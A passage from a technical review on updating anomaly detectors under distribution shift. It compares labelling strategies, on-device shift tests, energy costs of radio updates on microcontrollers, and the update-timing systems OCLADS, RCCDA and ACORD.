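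The larger worry is that the old model's mistakes become training labels. If a browser update makes legitimate connections look like attacks, NetSight may label them as attacks and learn to flag them more confidently. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite a study of a malware detector that deteriorated this way as it was retrained on its own unchecked labels.

### Careful selection or random sampling

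Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* that a shift signal is better for deciding how many items to label than which ones. They trained a classifier to recognise 21 types of household device from their traffic, then followed 3.38 million connections over two years, updating the classifier weekly.

They first labelled only the connections that looked unusual for the predicted device. In the week from 30 July 2022, the F-score for one smart speaker fell from 0.94 to 0.45, and a week later, after an update, it was 0.39. The unusual connections had covered only some of the speaker's new patterns. Random samples covered more of the new patterns and raised the average F-score from 0.917 to 0.965, but they required nearly four times as many labels.

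The comparison at a budget of 0.1%, or about 32 labels a week, is fairer.

| Connections labelled each week | Share labelled | Average F-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, full budget | 0.100% | 0.897 |
| Random, more when traffic looks more unusual | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| Random, arbitrary number up to the budget | 0.050% | 0.880 |
| Those with the lowest classifier confidence | 0.100% | 0.885 |

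With equal budgets, random sampling did slightly better than choosing the least confident predictions. The evidence for varying the number of labels is weaker, because the policy that followed the shift signal used 65% more labels than the arbitrary one it beat. Azizi and colleagues didn't test labelling a steady 0.083% each week, which might have done just as well.

Other recent work also finds that small labelling budgets can be effective. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) tested several selection methods on malware classifiers with budgets of 1% to 10%. At 10%, most of the methods produced classifiers that performed nearly as well as one trained on every label. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) considers a much tighter budget, which allows one label from each of a limited share of batches. The method therefore has to select both the batches and the item to label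 in each.

SSF's results favour careful selection and those of Azizi and colleagues favour random sampling, but the two studies tested different selection rules on different tasks. For an anomaly detector, the better choice depends on where the new behaviour's scores fall. Suppose 3% of connections score above the threshold, including every connection of a new legitimate kind that makes up 1% of traffic. An analyst who labelled 200 connections drawn at random from all traffic would label about two of the new kind, compared with about 67 if the 200 were drawn at random from those above the threshold.

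But labelling only the items that score above the threshold would miss attacks with ordinary scores, and training on those labels alone would distort the model's picture of normal traffic. Splitting the budget between high-scoring items and a random sample of the rest seems safer than relying on either alone, provided that training weights each group by its share of traffic.

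## Updating small devices over a limited radio link

Anomaly detectors often run on battery-powered sensors, such as one that monitors a pump for faults. The sensor usually runs on a microcontroller, a single-chip computer with very little memory, and it can reach a server only by radio. It can score new data but often can't retrain its model, so it has to send data to the server and receive a new model. The operator therefore has to decide where to run the shift test as well as when to update.

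### Memory

Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026), in *What changes after deployment?*, reviewed about 70 studies of models that learn on such devices. The table gives the working memory (RAM) and power of the hardware in those studies. The last column shows how many uncompressed 96×96-pixel colour images, at 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 bytes each, would fit in the largest RAM of each class.

| Hardware | RAM | Power when active | Images that fit |
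| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor built into a sensor | 8 kB | about 1 mW | 0 |
| Simplest microcontrollers (Cortex-M0) | 20–520 kB | 10–50 mW | 18 |
| Standard microcontrollers (Cortex-M4 and M7) | 60–512 kB | 20–600 mW | 18 |
| Low-power chips with several cores | 15 kB–64 MB | 10–66 mW | 2,300 |

A reference window of 1,000 such images takes up about 28 MB, while their anomaly scores, stored as four-byte numbers, take up 4 kB.

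The model also takes up much of the RAM. OCLADS, the system described below, uses an image model called mcunet-in1. Its 8-bit version needs 307 kB of RAM, according to the model list for *MCUNet*, a family of models for microcontrollers. The STM32F746, a microcontroller on which the *MCUNet* developers tested their models, has 320 kB. If the device's other software left enough room, the remaining 13 kB could hold two windows of 1,000 scores, but it could not hold half an image.

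Retraining needs even more memory, because the device must hold the model, the training data and the intermediate results of learning. Pavan and colleagues found that the stored data often take the most memory and that many studies leave them out of their memory figures. The OCLADS server keeps up to 3,000 images for training, which take up 83 MB at this image size.

### Energy and transmission

*TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between analysing data on the device and sending it elsewhere. Local analysis uses energy, memory and processing power, while sending data uses radio energy, bandwidth and time.

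Frederiksen, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) give figures that allow a rough comparison in *Link-Aware Energy-Frugal Continual Learning for Fault Detection in IoT Networks*. Their radio chip, the ESP32, draws 0.79 watts when sending and 0.33 watts when receiving. They estimate that their fault detector, an autoencoder with about 34,000 parameters, uses 6.6 millionths of a joule to score one item. The energy figures below assume a link of 1 megabit per second.

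| Action | Energy |
| --- | --- |
| Score 1,000 items with the autoencoder | 0.007 J |
| Send 1,000 four-byte scores | 0.025 J |
| Send one 96×96 image | 0.17 J |
| Send 1,000 images | 175 J |
| Receive mcunet-in1 with 8-bit parameters (0.64 MB) | 1.7 J |
| Receive mcunet-in1 with 32-bit parameters (2.6 MB) | 6.8 J |

These figures leave out protocol overhead and image compression, and compression could shrink the images considerably. Still, sending one uncompressed image takes as much energy as scoring about 26,000 items with this small autoencoder, so it makes sense to do as much of the processing as possible on the device.

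### Shift tests that fit on the device

A device with a few spare kilobytes can run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on its own anomaly scores. Using a 20-bin histogram takes even less memory, under 200 bytes for both windows. Comparing whole images with maximum mean discrepancy, or training a classifier to tell old images from new, is usually done on a server. Score tests miss shifts that leave the scores unchanged, so the device should also send the server an occasional random sample.

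*A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning* (Yamada and Matsutani, 2022) describes an early test for small devices that stores averages instead of a window of items. For each class, the device keeps the average of the training items and a running average of recent items. When an item gets a high anomaly score, the device starts a window and updates the running averages with each item that follows. At the end of the window, it raises an alarm if the running averages have moved far enough from the training averages.

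This test used 69 kB of memory on vibration data from cooling fans and ran on a Raspberry Pi Pico, which has 264 kB. Two tests that store batches of 235 items used 619 and 1,933 kB, too much for the Pico. Computing the distances took only 11 milliseconds per item, compared with 149 for the model's prediction.

The drawback was a longer delay. When a stream of network connections shifted, the new test took at least 843 items to raise an alarm, while the batch tests took 296. One cause is the alarm threshold, which Yamada and Matsutani base on how far single training items lie from their class average. An average of many items varies much less than a single item, so even a clear shift may not reach the threshold. The test would also miss a change in the spread of the data that left the averages unchanged.

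A more serious risk is that the method, which retrains the model after an alarm, would teach a fault monitor to treat damage as normal. The "shift" in the fan experiment was a change from an intact fan to a damaged one. In one version, the damaged pattern lasted only 50 readings, and a test with a 50-reading window raised its alarm 62 readings after the pattern began, when the fan data were already back to normal.

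Another option is to pool very small reports from many devices. Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023), in *Nazar*, considered a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on batches of a classifier's confidence scores. It did slightly better than a fixed confidence threshold for batches of more than four images, and worse for smaller ones. But they chose the threshold because batches create practical problems, such as deciding how long to wait for a device that produces few images. In their system, each phone reports whether the confidence score for its latest image fell below the threshold, along with details such as its location, and uploads only 1% of its images. The server looks for details that often accompany low confidence.

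The pooled flags can reveal a shift. Suppose the share of images flagged rises from its usual 10% to 15%. If the usual rate is known and the images are independent, about 250 reports give an 80% chance of detecting the rise at α = 5%. The flags themselves would take only 32 bytes.

Few later studies test for shift explicitly on small devices. Raghuwanshi and colleagues found 12 works on distribution shift in small-device models. Of the studies of repeated shifts that Pavan and colleagues reviewed, only two wait for a shift alarm before learning, and none reports energy use, so the total energy that many small updates use is largely unknown.

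### How OCLADS divides the work

OCLADS runs the shift test on the server. Marinova and colleagues assume that the device doesn't have enough memory to detect shifts, which is reasonable if the test uses images but less so if it uses anomaly scores. The device's model is a classifier trained on both normal and anomalous images, and its anomaly score is the estimated probability that an image is anomalous. New images arrive in batches of 64.

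1. For the first ten batches, the device sends every image, so that the server's training data include some rare anomalies.
2. After that, the device sends the images with a score of at least 0.25. If there are fewer than 15 of these, it sends the 15 with the highest scores.
3. The server obtains the correct labels, adds the images to its store, and continues training its own copy of the model on a mixture of old and new images.
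4. The server compares the new images with those from the previous batch, using the permutation test on one-class scores described earlier, at α = 5%.
5. If the test raises an alarm, the server sends its latest model to the device. Otherwise the device keeps the model it has.

High-scoring normal images are useful for training because the model is most likely to mistake them for anomalies. The server trains after every batch whether or not there is an alarm, so the test reduces the number of models sent but not the amount of labelling or training.

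Marinova and colleagues write in their introduction that the server sends a model only if there has been a shift and the new model is substantially better. But their procedure checks only for a shift and doesn't compare the new model with the deployed one.

### Results on simulated shifts

The experiments used CIFAR-10, with cats as the anomalies, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with the digit 1 as the anomaly. Anomalies made up 7% of each dataset. To create shifts, Marinova and colleagues added noise, fog, frost or extra brightness to whole batches, at medium or maximum strength. Each new condition began abruptly and lasted at least five batches.

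| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batches | 755 | 997 |
| Shifts | 54 | 73 |
| Shifts detected | 39 (72%) | 51 (70%) |
| False alarms | 35 | 47 |
| False alarms per batch without a shift | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Updates sent | 74 | 98 |
| Updates that followed no shift | 47% | 48% |

The false-alarm rate matches the chosen α, yet almost half of the updates followed no shift. That share would be higher on most real streams, where shifts are rarer than in this simulation, which had about one every 14 batches. With one shift per 100 batches and the same error rates, about 87% of the updates would follow no shift.

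Marinova and colleagues compared OCLADS with four other ways of timing the updates, using the F-score averaged over the two classes and over all batches so far. They show the scores only as curves and compare them in words.

| When the device gets a new model | Updates, CIFAR-10 | Updates, SVHN | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After every batch | 755 | 997 | Best |
| After an OCLADS alarm | 74 | 98 | Close to the best |
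| After every real shift, with no false alarms | 54 | 73 | Similar to OCLADS |
| At random times | 74 | 98 | Worse than OCLADS |
| Never | 0 | 0 | Worst |

OCLADS therefore came close to the best performance with a tenth of the updates. Its advantage over random timing suggests that the alarms came at useful moments, but the study doesn't compare it with updating every tenth batch. The study draws the random times from a discrete Gaussian distribution, and if that bunched the updates together, evenly spaced ones might have done better.

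Perfect timing made surprisingly little difference, given that OCLADS missed more than a quarter of the shifts. Perhaps the missed shifts were mild and hardly affected the model. The false alarms may also have helped. When a shift triggers an alarm, the server may have trained on as few as 15 images from the new conditions. It keeps improving its model afterwards but doesn't send the improvements until the next alarm, so a false alarm a few batches later can deliver a better model.

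### How much energy the alarms save

Sending a tenth as many models cuts radio energy by less than 90%, because the device still uploads images from every batch. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it sent at least 11,815 images. Uploading them takes about 2,060 joules, based on the ESP32 figures above. The table also includes the energy for receiving models.

| Model format | Update after every batch | OCLADS | Saving |
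| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit parameters | 7,170 J | 2,560 J | 64% |
| 8-bit parameters | 3,340 J | 2,190 J | 34% |

Once the model is compressed, uploads use most of the energy, so better timing of the updates saves much less. The saving also depends on the size of the uploaded images. Marinova and colleagues enlarged the images from 32×32 pixels to suit the model, but a device could send the originals and let the server enlarge them. Uploads would then take a ninth as much energy, and the saving with 32-bit parameters would be 86%.

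### What the simulation leaves out

Marinova and colleagues assume that correct labels arrive in time for training. The device sends at least 24% of the CIFAR-10 images, and each of these needs a label. If labels arrived ten batches late, the server could still detect a shift on time, because the test uses no labels. But the model it sent would not have been trained on the new conditions and might be no better than the old one.

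The shifts were also abrupt. The test compares only neighbouring batches, so it would have little power to detect gradually thickening fog, and it has only one good chance to detect an abrupt shift. If it misses, there is about a 49% chance that a false alarm will trigger a model update in the roughly 13 batches left in an average interval. Keeping the reference window fixed until the next update would give the test more chances to detect the shift.

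New models could cause false alarms by changing which images the device selects. This is an inference, since the study doesn't measure the effect, but the overall false-alarm rate of 5% doesn't rule it out. CIFAR-10 had only 74 updates. If each one raised the chance of a false alarm in the next batch from 5% to 10%, there would be about four extra false alarms, too few to notice when the total varies by about six by chance. The switch from sending everything to sending a selection after the tenth batch could also trigger an alarm.

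Finally, the simulated radio link never fails. On a real link, the model sent after an alarm could get lost, and the test would probably not raise a second alarm because the conditions would no longer be changing. The server should therefore keep sending the model until the device confirms that it has arrived.

### Limiting the number of updates

OCLADS has no fixed budget for updates. Even if nothing changes, testing at α = 5% triggers an update about every 20 batches, and frequent shifts trigger more. A sensitive test can use up a device's resources quickly. In one experiment in *Lite-RVFL* (2025), a method that retrains after each alarm retrained 22 times on a stream described as having three shifts.

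Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, control the average number of updates directly. They avoid shift tests, which they consider too demanding for small devices, and use the model's loss on recent labelled data. Their rule keeps a running debt $Q_t$ for past updates:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + \lambda u_t - \bar\lambda).$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if the device updates at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\lambda$ is the cost of an update, and $\bar\lambda$ is the average spending allowed per step. The device updates when

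$$V G_t > \lambda Q_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 - \lambda\bar\lambda,$$

where $G_t$ is the estimated benefit of an update and $V$ sets how much that benefit counts. In the experiments, $G_t$ is high if the loss is well above its lowest past value or has just risen sharply.

Suppose an update uses 1 unit and the budget is 0.1 units per step, or one update every ten steps. With no debt, the benefit $V G_t$ has to exceed 0.4. Right after an update, the debt is 0.9 and the required benefit is 1.3. Both then fall by 0.1 per step, and the required benefit is back to 0.4 after nine steps. A large enough rise in loss can still trigger several updates in a row, but the resulting debt is larger and takes longer to clear. Total use can exceed the budget by at most the debt left at the end.

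Piaseczny and colleagues tested the rule on image classifiers over 250 steps with this 10% budget. They used the datasets PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and DigitsDG, which contains digits from several sources. The new kinds of image arrived either in sudden bursts or in slow waves. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Policy | PACS, bursts | PACS, waves | Digits, bursts | Digits, waves |
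| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RCCDA | 72.8% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 65.0% |
| Every tenth step | 65.1% | 61.0% | 69.8% | 63.5% |
| Random steps | 64.0% | 61.8% | 71.4% | 63.6% |
| When loss passes a threshold, if the budget allows | 67.4% | 54.5% | 71.9% | 57.4% |

RCCDA did best in all four cases, but its lead over a fixed schedule on the digits was 7.8 points with bursts and only 1.5 with waves. A 1.5-point lead is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 7.5 to 11 points for these two policies. Good timing therefore seems most useful when shifts are abrupt. The threshold policy did badly with waves because a slow rise in loss seldom triggered it, so it left much of its budget unused.

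RCCDA needs labelled data at every step to measure the loss, but its budget counts only the updates, not the labelling. A detector trained only on normal data could instead use its reconstruction error, which needs no labels. But that error also rises during an attack, so the rule could use its limited updates to train the detector on attack data.

### Limiting the energy

A battery holds a fixed amount of energy, and limiting the average update rate doesn't directly limit the total energy that updates use. Frederiksen and colleagues set a total budget in joules for their system, ACORD. ACORD has no shift test; the device sends readings to the server when its autoencoder detects a possible fault in them or in nearby readings. The server labels the readings according to whether the owner reported a fault, retrains the model on them and some older data, and sends the updated model back to the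 device.

ACORD adjusts the size of both transmissions to the speed of the link and the energy budget. On a slow link, the device sends fewer readings around each suspected fault. The server shrinks the model by setting its smallest parameters to zero (pruning) or by storing every parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. Pruning harms accuracy more than 8-bit storage does for the same reduction in size, so the server switches to 8 bits when it would otherwise have to prune heavily. If the link slows to a quarter of its speed, switching to 8 bits alone keeps the download time about the same.

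In the main experiments, the device monitored a pump, and each reading contained 50 measurements. Without compression, sending 401 readings at 1 megabit per second takes about 0.51 joules, and receiving the model takes about 0.36. A budget of 60 joules is therefore enough for about 69 rounds. Scoring all of the roughly 198,000 test readings takes only 1.3 joules.

These calculations leave out the power the device draws between transmissions. A standard Cortex-M4 microcontroller draws 20 to 60 milliwatts when active, according to Pavan and colleagues. At that rate, it would use up 60 joules in 17 to 50 minutes. The radio budget therefore determines battery life only if the device sleeps most of the time.

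Frederiksen and colleagues compared ACORD with periodic sampling and with Hawk, an earlier system that also sends data when its model detects something but never adjusts the amount. ACORD detected a larger share of the faults, with an improvement of up to 42.8%, especially when energy was limited or the link was slow. But the data contain only seven faults, and three out of seven is 42.9%, so the largest gain may amount to three faults. Hawk also stopped monitoring once it had used up its budget. The comparison would have been fairer if Hawk had kept using its last model, which would have required almost no additional resources.

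The three systems differ in what they limit and in what triggers an update.

| System | Trigger for an update | Limit | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OCLADS | Shift between neighbouring batches | None | For every image sent |
| RCCDA | High or rising loss, weighed against past updates | Average update rate | At every step |
| ACORD | Possible fault | Total energy | For the readings around each possible fault |

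If updates depend on alarms or suspected faults, an outdated model can stay in use for a long time when neither occurs. A time limit can prevent this. The system in *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) trains after a shift alarm, when its store of questionable data is full, or when a set time has passed without a shift, as long as it has some data to train on. *Drift-Aware Adaptive Semantic Codec Update Strategy for Dynamic Semantic Communications* (2026) calculates an update rate from the strength of the shift and how long updates wait in a queue, rather than testing each batch. It recalculates the rate when the data change.

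Limiting how long a device can go without an update would take very little energy in a system like OCLADS. Updates in its experiments came about every ten batches, so a limit of 50 batches would rarely have forced one. The limit would matter more with a strict α on a quiet stream, where a missed shift could otherwise leave the device with an outdated model for months.
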